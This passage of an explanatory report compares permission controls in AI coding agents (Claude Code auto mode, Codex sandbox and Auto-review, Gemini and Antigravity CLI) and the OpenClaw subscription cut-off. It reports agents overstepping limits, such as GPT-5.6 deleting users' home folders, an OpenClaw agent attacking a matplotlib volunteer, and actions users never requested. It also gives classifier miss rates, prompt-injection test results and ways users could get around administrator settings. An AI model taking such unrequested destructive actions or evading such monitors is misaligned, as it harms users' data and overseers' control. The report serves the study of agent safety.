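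Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

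This comparison involves real work, but auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have had different habits or tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than the other, that alone would change the ratio.

Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, ran a third test. Over two weeks it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

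The results on the held-out attacks are good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had received. But the 7% miss rate also includes the attacks it had worked from. Anthropic cautions against expecting the same rate in ordinary use, since Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

### An independent stress test

The figures above all come from Anthropic. The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), was published on April 4, 11 days after auto mode launched. The researchers wrote 128 prompts for tasks in running and maintaining software systems. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open exactly what Claude could touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. Claude's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers checked each against a predetermined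 correct answer.

Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project, which Claude Code approves without running the classifier. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts the 17% that Anthropic reported, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. They also tested an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since strengthened. But the result fits Anthropic's own finding that the classifier tends to misjudge what the user has permitted. Careless users are likely to give vague instructions, so the ambiguous cases are especially relevant to them. Nobody has published a comparable figure for people reviewing the same actions, and people may well do badly too.

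### How much bypass mode matters

A rough calculation shows how the share of bypass sessions limits what any classifier can achieve. Suppose that Claude proposes 1,000 dangerous commands, spread evenly over all interactive sessions. With 25% of the sessions in bypass mode, 250 of the commands run without review. The number that run among the other 750 depends on the reviewer:

| Reviewer of the other 750 commands | Share stopped | Reviewed commands that run | Total that run |
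|---|---|---|---|
| People, average in the tester study | 13.6% | 648 | 898 |
| People after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 713 | 963 |
| Auto mode, tester study | 89% | 83 | 333 |
| Auto mode, stress test on ambiguous tasks | 19% | 608 | 858 |

Based on the tester study's figures, replacing human approval with auto mode prevents about 565 of the 1,000 commands from running. Of the 333 that still run, 250 come from bypass mode, so a perfect classifier would stop only the other 83. Under these assumptions, Anthropic would stop more commands, about 111, by persuading half of the bypass users to switch to auto mode.

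The calculation assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in every mode, that bypass mode stops none of them, and that nobody changes modes when the default changes. It also ignores the other modes and any rules that users have written. A dangerous command that runs in a disposable container may harm nothing, so the 250 would be much less alarming if most bypass users followed Anthropic's advice to isolate their agents.

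The last row of the table comes from a different kind of task, so it can't be compared directly with the rates for people. It still shows how much the conclusion depends on the 89%. If most dangerous commands resemble those in the stress test, the classifier's misses matter more than bypass mode.

### Classifiers and sandboxes

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he objects to relying on it. The classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he worries most about prompt injection, where an attacker keeps looking for the cases that get through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about such attacks, which include a comparison with OpenAI's Codex that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. He also doubts that any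 version of auto mode could protect against some malicious software packages.

Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A classifier has to judge each action correctly, but an agent without the password for the production database can't delete it, whether by misunderstanding or because an attacker tricked it. Limiting access also makes the ambiguous cases in the stress test matter less, because a wrong guess about what the user meant can do less damage.

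Anthropic said in March that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance. Each new capability needs configuration, and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Careless users are unlikely to spend an afternoon deciding which folders and websites an agent needs. The hobbyist's agent also needs her email and her card to do its jobs, so a sandbox that cut off both would make it useless to her. The main advantage of auto mode as a restraint on careless users is that it requires nothing from them.

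The two approaches can work together, since a sandbox limits the damage from commands that the classifier wrongly approves. Claude Code includes a sandbox that restricts its shell commands' access to files and the network, but the user has to turn it on.

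## Sandboxes and approval settings in OpenAI's Codex and Google's coding agents

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox by default. It can edit files in the project and run routine commands without asking, but it can't access the network or change files elsewhere on the computer unless the user agrees. Google's command-line agents rely mainly on permission prompts, and the newer one, Antigravity CLI, has its sandbox off by default. In all these products, a user can remove the checks with a single option.

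### Codex's two controls

Codex separates what the agent can do from when it has to ask. The sandbox sets the technical limits, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and get permission to go beyond them. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which also covers any program Codex starts, such as a test runner. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes:

| Sandbox mode | Files and commands | Network |
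|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Codex can read files, but needs approval to edit them or run commands | Off |
| Workspace-write (the usual default) | Codex can also edit files in the project and run routine commands there | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Full access | No limits | On |

Under the default approval policy, "on request", Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to leave. Under "never", it doesn't ask at all, as in Claude Code's bypass mode, but the sandbox stays in place. If a command needs the network and the sandbox forbids it, the command fails and Codex has to continue without network access. A user can therefore leave Codex running overnight with no prompts and still have it contained.

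Some smaller defaults also help careless users. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where a deleted file may be gone for good. In workspace-write mode, it can't change the project's Git records without permission, so committed work should survive a bad command, though uncommitted changes don't have this protection. Web searches use OpenAI's index instead of live pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to prompt injection.

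The limits are less firm for outside services such as email. Codex always requires approval before it uses a connected tool labeled destructive, but this safeguard works only if the tool's developer labeled it correctly.

In August 2026, OpenAI made Codex rely even less on approval prompts and even more on its sandbox. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that on August 20 the company retired "untrusted", a stricter policy that asked users about commands that could change something, even when the sandbox allowed them. Users who still want these prompts have to write rules for particular commands, such as publishing code to a shared repository. Later that month, OpenAI fixed a flaw in the Linux and Windows sandboxes that had allowed access to some locations Codex couldn't check. The loss of the prompts probably matters less than the sandbox repair, because people stopped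 few dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study.

### What happens without the sandbox

One Codex launch option, "dangerously bypass approvals and sandbox" (or "yolo" for short), removes both controls. Users of the Codex app can get the same result by choosing full access from a menu. OpenAI marks the option as an elevated risk and doesn't generally recommend it.

Giving Codex full access can be sensible inside a Docker container, a common way of isolating software. OpenAI tells users to do this, and to rely on the container for isolation, if Codex's own sandbox doesn't work there. Even then, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

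Full access on an ordinary computer contributed to several losses of data in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, as saying that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. Most often, the user had enabled full access with no sandbox and no second agent reviewing actions. To get a temporary folder, the model tried to redirect HOME, the variable programs use to find the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

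The model made this error after its users had switched off Codex's default controls. With those controls on, the command would normally have failed because the personal folder is outside the project, and Codex would have had to ask for approval before trying again outside the sandbox.

OpenAI's Sottiaux wrote that the system shouldn't behave this way even in full access, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. He promised to update the instructions Codex gives the model, guide more users toward safer modes, and add safeguards to the harness. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that two developers had already complained publicly.

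By August 20, Codex was checking the target of every deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a short summary of later reporting by The Decoder. A similar deletion check still runs in Claude Code's bypass mode. The fix came about five weeks after Sottiaux's explanation, and full access remained available.

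OpenAI could in principle have used the sandbox settings included in Codex's requests to identify the sessions at risk before anyone complained. It chose to make full access less dangerous and to discourage people from using it, much as Anthropic did with bypass mode.

Another August change may keep some users in a risky mode for longer. Resumed Codex sessions now restore their earlier permissions "instead of silently falling back to current defaults," according to OpenAI's release notes, quoted in Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*. This helps users who chose strict settings, but someone who gave Codex full access for one job on Monday might resume the session on Thursday with full access still on.

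### Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 for much the same reason that Anthropic built auto mode. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that frequent approval requests push users into full access or lead them to approve commands they don't understand. Other users write rules that allow far too much. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had given Codex standing permission to launch a second copy of itself with both controls off.

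With Auto-review, a second agent answers the main agent's requests to leave the sandbox. The main agent's limits stay the same, and actions within them run without further review. Requests go to the user by default, so users have to turn Auto-review on. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a launch option added in August, "approve for me", that lets them do so without editing settings files.

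According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool results and the proposed action. It assesses the action's risk and whether the user has authorized it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorization from the user, and the reviewer denies anything it rates as critical. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

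After a denial, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a much safer approach or ask the user. Codex ends the current turn after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

This differs from auto mode in a few ways that matter for unattended work:

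- Auto-review sits on top of a sandbox that is on by default. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, so its classifier has to judge many commands that Codex would simply contain.
- OpenAI's reviewer sees the results of the agent's tools and some of what the agent has written. Anthropic withholds both from its classifier. The extra context may help the reviewer recognize what the user wanted, but it also exposes the reviewer to hostile text and to the agent's own arguments.
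- Codex stops after repeated denials. Claude Code now lets an unattended run continue.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the denied cases. In the other three it stopped and asked the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

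The high approval rate is reassuring only if the reviewer catches dangerous requests. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as transferring data the user hadn't meant to share. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories: running an attacker's code, revealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the denial rate fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that when the reviewer let these added cases through, it was mostly because they weren't serious enough to block.

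To measure false alarms, OpenAI tested Auto-review on real requests that its employees had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that users would approve. It is weaker evidence that the approved actions were safe, because people approve nearly everything.

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and a model that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look routine. The reviewer also doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it can't prevent damage there, such as the deletion of uncommitted work. Auto-review offers no protection in full-access mode, because Codex then has no sandbox boundary and doesn't request approval.

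### Gemini CLI and its replacement

According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI reads files without asking, but by default it asks the user before writing a file or running a shell command. When it runs unattended, it blocks any action it would otherwise ask about.

Users could loosen this by letting Gemini CLI edit files without asking, and could save that choice as their default. But Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* says that users can turn on YOLO mode, which approves every action, only with an option typed at launch. They could put that option in a script to avoid prompts, but they could not save YOLO mode in the settings and forget it was on.

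Google set June 18, 2026 as the date on which Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI for unpaid and Google One users. It is the command-line version of Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* lists four permission settings:

| Setting | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Strict | Read without asking. Everything else needs approval |
| Request review (default) | Run commands, change files and call outside services after the user approves, or if she has approved them in advance |
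| Proceed in sandbox | Run commands without asking, inside an isolated container |
| Always proceed | Run commands and change files directly on the user's computer, with no prompts |

By default, the program turns off access to files outside the project and asks the user to review the agent's artifacts, such as its written plans. But the sandbox is also off by default, so an approved command runs on the user's real files.

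Antigravity CLI makes it easier than Gemini CLI to turn off approval prompts permanently. "Always proceed" is an ordinary choice in the settings menu, and the program saves its settings to a file, so a hobbyist who selects it to finish one tedious job could still be using it months later. The program also has a "dangerously skip permissions" launch option, the same name Claude Code uses.

Google's guide is for people of all levels, "including beginners", and has them try this option in a section called "Living dangerously". The exercise is harmless, since the agent just collects some news and writes it to two files. The guide tells readers to use the option with care and says it can be useful when "things are local and in your control". That is poor advice for a hobbyist, whose local files may be the ones she most needs to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI at least tell users to put the agent in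 a container first.

Some users also missed features of the older program. In *Antigravity CLI missing Gemini CLI features*, a post on Google's developer forum, one person complained about a "forced migration". They could no longer switch between planning, building and automatically accepting changes, or view the agent's edits in VS Code. They also reported that the agent edited files without asking, even though they had selected "request review".

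That last complaint conflicts with Google's guide, which says the setting pauses the agent before file changes unless the user has already approved them. One possible explanation is that the user agreed to trust the folder, which Antigravity CLI asks about in each new folder. Agreeing gives the program permission "to read, edit, and execute files here", and a user might not realize how much this covers. The post describes one person's experience, so it may also reflect a bug or a misunderstanding. Losing a convenient view of the changes is more serious if the agent makes them without asking.

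Antigravity CLI can also run some of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Google's permission settings then control what the model can do on the user's computer, and Claude Code's auto mode does not apply. Anthropic still controls the model's training, but the user has chosen Google's approval step over Anthropic's.

### One deletion command in four products

Suppose the hobbyist has written no rules of her own and asks her agent to free up disk space while it works on a project. The agent finds a large folder of old photos elsewhere on her computer and tries to delete it.

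| Product | Default setting | Least careful setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The classifier reviews the command and should block it, because the photos existed before the session | Bypass mode runs it, since this folder isn't one of the critical paths |
| Codex | The sandbox blocks it, and Codex asks her for permission to run it outside | Full access runs it, after a check of the target |
| Gemini CLI | It asks her | YOLO mode runs it |
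| Antigravity CLI | It asks her | "Always proceed" runs it |

Under each product's least careful settings, she probably loses the photos. Codex's newer check is unlikely to prevent this. It should help when a command points to the wrong folder by accident, as in the July deletions, but here the command points to the folder the agent selected.

The defaults differ more than is apparent from the table. Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI would all prompt the hobbyist before the deletion, but she will have answered a different number of prompts by then. Codex requests approval only for actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, which would have been 7.2% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot. Google's tools request approval for any shell command she hasn't already approved, so the deletion prompt may come after dozens of harmless ones. Anthropic's testers became much less attentive as prompts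 accumulated. Users are therefore more likely to consider a prompt carefully when prompts are rare, though nobody has compared these products on that point.

If she is asleep, an unanswered question protects the photos but also holds up the work. In Codex, she could avoid the delay by choosing the "never" approval setting and keeping the sandbox. The deletion would then fail, and the agent would carry on with the project. Auto-review would let a second agent decide. That agent should refuse, because the deletion is irreversible and a request for disk space doesn't clearly cover family photos, but the sandbox would have stopped the command without interpreting her request.

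### Testing Auto-review against prompt injection

An unattended agent may delete the wrong folder by mistake, or it may read a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026, against such attacks. The test didn't include Google's agents.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one 10 times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, for example by leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic reported these results:

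| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The bypass result shows that auto mode contributed little to Claude's perfect score. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack with almost no checks in the harness, so auto mode had very little to stop. In this test, a user who had recklessly turned off Claude Code's checks was safer from prompt injection than one who had chosen Auto-review in Codex. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models and not all the safeguards a real product might have.

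Auto-review made a bigger difference. Based on the percentages, about 137 of 720 attacks succeeded with full access and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of roughly 69%.

That is still far less than OpenAI's own tests would suggest. If full access let 137 attacks through and the reviewer caught 99.3% of them, only about one should have succeeded. This estimate assumes that the same attacks fooled the main agent in both settings, and it applies a rate from synthetic cases to a different set of attacks, but the gap is still large. Either the reviewer missed a much larger share of Trajectory Labs' attacks than of OpenAI's test cases, or many harmful actions never reached it.

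The second explanation is plausible because both harnesses controlled a web browser through tools that Trajectory Labs had built, and Codex did worse on tasks that involved the browser. Auto-review examines a connected tool's action only if the action needs approval, which can depend on the tool's labels. Anthropic doesn't report how these tools were labeled. OpenAI's own browser extension has other safeguards, which Trajectory Labs didn't test.

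Anthropic also paid for the comparison and used it to promote auto mode, so a repeat by someone else would be useful. But some of the test's design choices should have favored OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting, "max", while the Claude models ran on "high", and Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model.

OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results on August 7, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change them. In an August 3 update, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated attacker, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The model did worse when the attacks came through tools and outside content, which is how they usually reach an unattended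 agent. These figures are for the model, not Auto-review, so they don't show how much the new version improved.

### Who can lock the settings

A company can impose limits that its employees can't change from their own settings. In Codex, administrators can restrict the sandbox and the approval policy and decide who reviews requests. Employees can write their own instructions for Auto-review, but the company's take precedence. In Claude Code, an administrator can lock the default mode and remove bypass mode.

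When rules conflict, Gemini CLI applies the one with the highest score. To calculate a rule's score, the program divides its priority, a number from 0 to 999, by 1,000 and adds 1 for a built-in rule, 2 for a user's rule or 3 for an administrator's. YOLO mode uses a built-in rule that allows everything, and built-in rules can score at most 1.999. An administrator's ban on shell commands scores at least 3, so it still applies when an employee launches YOLO mode.

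Administrators have to use these rules because changing the default approval mode isn't enough. In Google's order of precedence, an option typed at launch overrides even the system-wide settings file, so an employee could still choose YOLO mode. An environment variable can also change where Gemini CLI looks for that file, so an employee with enough control over her own computer might be able to get around the company's settings.

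An individual user has nobody above her in this hierarchy. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sandbox as running commands "with limits you control", which is literally true for a hobbyist. She can choose full access or rewrite the reviewer's instructions. Codex's code is public, so she could also alter the program. OpenAI would still receive her requests and could refuse them, but it doesn't require her to keep the sandbox to use the model.

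OpenAI has more control when it also supplies the computer. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and it deletes any passwords or keys stored for the job before the agent starts. The user can turn on internet access, which is off by default, but she can't give the agent access to the files on her laptop without going back to the local version.

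## Rate limits and the 2026 cut-off of OpenClaw from subscriptions

Users can't turn off a cap that a provider enforces on its own servers, the way they can turn off their agent's permission prompts. In 2026 Anthropic and Google used this kind of control against OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs around the clock. Both companies objected to people running it on flat-rate subscriptions, but neither required users to supervise it. Anthropic still allowed OpenClaw at a higher price, and by mid-June the agent could draw on Claude subscriptions again.

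### How the limits work

Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets three rates for each model on its API: requests per minute, input tokens per minute and output tokens per minute. The allowance refills continuously, and a customer who exceeds it gets an error and has to wait. Anthropic also caps monthly spending. It assigns each customer to a tier based on past usage and account standing. These are the standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5:

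| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spend cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 2 million | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 5 million | 1 million | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 10 million | 2 million | $200,000 |

New customers may start with lower limits, and the largest negotiate their own and have no monthly cap.

For a runaway agent, the spend cap matters more than the rate limits. OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A customer on the Start tier who used her full allowance would spend $16 a minute and reach the $500 cap in about half an hour. The API would then refuse her requests until the next month, unless Anthropic raised her limit. She can set a lower cap to limit how much an agent stuck in a loop could spend.

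Flat-rate subscriptions limit usage over longer periods. Claude plans have both a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. Google's Antigravity does too, according to a subscriber in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*. OpenAI's Codex draws on a ChatGPT subscription.

A weekly cap restricts an agent that works nonstop. In April 2026, one Claude subscriber estimated that a full five-hour window used about 10% of the weekly limit, and another had just seen one use 20%. At those rates, such an agent would use up its weekly limit in 25 to 50 hours. But an agent that mostly waits for messages might never reach the cap.

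### Why a limit on volume doesn't stop one command

Suppose the hobbyist runs her agent on Opus 5.5 through the API, and the agent issues a command to delete her photos. The request contains 50,000 tokens of earlier conversation, and the model's reply, including the command, is 100 tokens long.

The command is one of the 4,000 requests she can make that minute on the Start tier. It uses 2.5% of her input allowance for the minute and 0.025% of her output allowance. It costs about 20 cents, or 0.04% of her monthly cap. If Anthropic cut every limit to a tenth of its current level, the command would still go through.

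Limits are more useful against harms that build up over many requests, such as an agent writing one unwanted email after another. Even then, the model could write a short script that sends 500 emails from the user's computer without further requests to the provider. A limit could also make things worse by cutting off an agent halfway through reorganizing a database.

### What OpenClaw is

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that runs on the user's computer and acts as a personal assistant. It connects a model to apps such as WhatsApp, Discord and Slack, and it can manage files, browse the web and run shell commands, according to OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*. It keeps memory between conversations and can work overnight. People use it to build agents like the hobbyist's, which has access to her email, card and code.

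The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it in January 2026 after Anthropic complained that the name sounded too much like Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that an estimated 135,000 copies were running by early April.

Users choose which model OpenClaw runs on, and many chose Claude. They could pay for each token with an API key, but a Claude subscription was much cheaper for heavy use. OpenClaw could send requests with the user's subscription login, or it could start Claude Code on the user's computer and pass tasks to it, and Anthropic later treated these two methods differently.

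### From the first blocks to April

Anthropic's first blocks, in January 2026, disrupted another open-source harness, OpenCode, which had identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code so that people could use it through their Claude subscriptions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards against this. Its abuse filters also banned some users by mistake, and the company began reversing those bans.

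*Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that Anthropic published terms in mid-February saying that subscription logins were only for its own products, and dates a wave of restrictions by Google to February 12–14. Google cut off subscribers who had used their Antigravity login in OpenClaw, without warning them. Google's Varun Mohan said the company had seen a "massive increase in malicious usage of the Antigravity backend" that degraded service for others, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

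"Malicious" is an odd word for what many of these people had done. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying subscriber wrote that OpenClaw had switched to the Antigravity login by itself and that they noticed only afterwards. Another user reported being banned for using an extension that tracked their remaining quota. The restrictions evidently depended on which program used the login, so even someone who carefully approved every action could lose access.

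Reports differ on how much access people lost. PiunikaWeb wrote that they lost their whole Google account, including YouTube. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* reports that Google said it had cut off only Antigravity, and a user in the forum thread agreed.

Google reversed the restrictions about two weeks later. A staff member announced an automated "unban" for all affected accounts, and RyanShook (2026) shared Google's notice on February 28 in *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access*. The rule stayed in place, and the Antigravity terms give OpenClaw as an example of a violation. Google has since banned users of two other harnesses, Pi and omp, for the same reason. One user lost access 20 minutes after buying a plan, according to *Antigravity login bans for omp and Pi agent users*.

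OpenAI was more welcoming. Steinberger announced on February 14 that he was joining the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's support. Around the same time, OpenAI let subscribers use their Codex plans in OpenCode and other outside harnesses. By April, users could run OpenClaw through Codex on a ChatGPT subscription, as *Switching OpenClaw to CLI backends for Claude and Codex* (2026) explains.

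Anthropic's main cut-off came on April 4. According to the company's email to subscribers, which firloop posted on the discussion site Hacker News in *Anthropic no longer allowing Claude Code subscriptions to use OpenClaw*, subscriptions would no longer cover outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. Subscribers could still use them with Claude if they turned on "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go option. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance, and refunds. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin had asked the company to reconsider, but they say they only delayed the change by a week.

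### How the cut-off came undone

Later in April, OpenClaw said Anthropic's staff had again allowed it to work through Claude Code, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Quietly Blesses OpenClaw's Claude CLI Reuse*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* describes a compromise Anthropic announced in mid-May, which would give subscribers a separate monthly credit for automated use, including outside agents such as OpenClaw. Many users disliked this too. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that some called the change "gaslighting" and said they were switching to Codex, and that OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it.

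The credit was supposed to start on June 15. But Anthropic paused the plan that day and said that outside apps still drew on subscription limits, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026).

In practice, whether a subscription covered an app's use depended on how the app connected. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) shows that in July the harness Pi still displayed a warning that Anthropic would bill people per token if they used their Claude login directly. OpenClaw's current documentation says users can instead connect through their own copy of Claude Code, and that this draws on their subscription.

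Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* makes a similar distinction. Developers may not route requests through their users' subscription logins or store those logins, but people may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. OpenClaw also lets users paste in a subscription token, which it saves and can use to contact Anthropic's servers directly. This seems hard to reconcile with the rule.

In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some plans, worth $100 or $200 for individual Max subscribers, according to its *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. A subscriber could presumably spend these on OpenClaw by giving it an API key. OpenClaw has continued to grow, and a major new version in September simplified its setup, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

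The strict version of the cut-off lasted a few weeks, or about ten weeks if it ended with the June notice. As part of these changes, Anthropic never asked OpenClaw's users to use a sandbox or review their agent's actions. Even when OpenClaw works through Claude Code, approvals "remain under OpenClaw control", according to OpenClaw's documentation.

### Cost, capacity or competition

Anthropic gave three main reasons for its restrictions:

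- **Cost.** Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools."
- **Capacity.** The April email said the tools "put an outsized strain on our systems", and that Anthropic had to prioritize customers using its core products.
- **Missing information.** In January, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar said that unauthorized harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns the company couldn't properly diagnose. Users then tended to blame the model.

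Running OpenClaw could cost far more than a subscription, although estimates vary widely. The Next Web puts a day of continuous use at $1,000 to $5,000 in API prices. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who calls himself a demanding user puts his cost at $25 to $50 a day. Even that is $750 to $1,500 a month, roughly four to seven times the price of a $200 subscription.

Critics saw the cut-off as an attempt to favor Claude Code. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source. In the Hacker News discussion, one subscriber argued that the five-hour and weekly limits already managed capacity, and that Anthropic could lower them for everyone if they were too generous. The subscriber added that Claude Code could also use up a whole plan by running tasks on a loop, so it shouldn't matter which program used the tokens.

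Another commenter replied that a flat price works only because most people don't use their full allowance. People sleep and take weekends off, but an OpenClaw agent doesn't have to, and he guessed it might use six to eight times as much as a person. Cherny himself replied that the change was "more about engineering constraints". He said his team were fans of open source and that he had just sent OpenClaw some code to improve its caching, according to TechDaily's *Anthropic's Claude Code to Charge Extra for OpenClaw Usage*.

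Caching, which means reusing text the model has already processed, cuts the price of input on Opus 5.5 from $4 to $0.20 per million tokens. An agent resends its whole conversation at every step, so a harness that caches badly can cost up to 20 times as much for the same input. This supports Cherny's argument that it mattered which program used the tokens, though Anthropic hasn't published figures for OpenClaw.

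Anthropic's first blocks also came before Steinberger's move, which is some evidence against the idea that it was retaliating against OpenAI. But the critics were right that Anthropic favored its own products, since the email says so. Both cost and competition could easily have played a part.

Neither explanation has much to do with recklessness. The April email doesn't mention accidents or supervision, even though an OpenClaw agent had publicly attacked a volunteer at the software project matplotlib two months earlier. One Hacker News commenter called OpenClaw a "walking attack surface", but his main point was also about cost. If Anthropic had considered the agent too dangerous to run unsupervised, charging more for it would have been a strange remedy, because the hobbyist could have turned on extra usage on April 4 and kept running it with every confirmation prompt switched off.

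Anthropic could evidently recognize many of these agents, since it billed OpenClaw separately even when OpenClaw was working through Claude Code. Anthropic hasn't explained how it did this, but *Switching OpenClaw to CLI backends for Claude and Codex* points out that OpenClaw set a variable marking each session as managed by another program. The company used this ability for billing, and could also have used it to require extra checks for at least some of these sessions.

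This kind of detection also made mistakes. In *Anthropic Broke My OpenClaw Stack. GPT 5.4 Put It Back Together*, Neas reports that Cherny said some of the blocking of OpenClaw through Claude Code looked like the result of an overactive abuse classifier.

### Where the users went

Nobody has published figures on what OpenClaw's Claude subscribers did after April 4. Some went to OpenAI, including Neas, who rebuilt his setup on GPT-5.4. The Forrester analyst found the metered price unacceptable. Others looked into models they could run on their own computers, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Companies such as Qwen, MiniMax and Z.ai offered subscriptions that worked with OpenClaw, and the Antigravity subscriber who complained to Google wrote that Kimi and MiniMax advertised that they worked with it.

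The best usage data comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. It ranks the models that OpenClaw users run through it. The May figures come from OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026) and the December figures from OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*:

| Rank | Early May 2026 | Tokens in a month | Early December 2026 | Tokens in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
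| 1 | GLM 5 Turbo | 885 billion | Step 5 Preview | 3.03 trillion |
| 2 | MiniMax M2.7 | 859 billion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 1.54 trillion |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 827 billion | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1.41 trillion |
| 4 | Nemotron 3 Super | 755 billion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 965 billion |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 560 billion | GLM 5.3 Flash | 523 billion |

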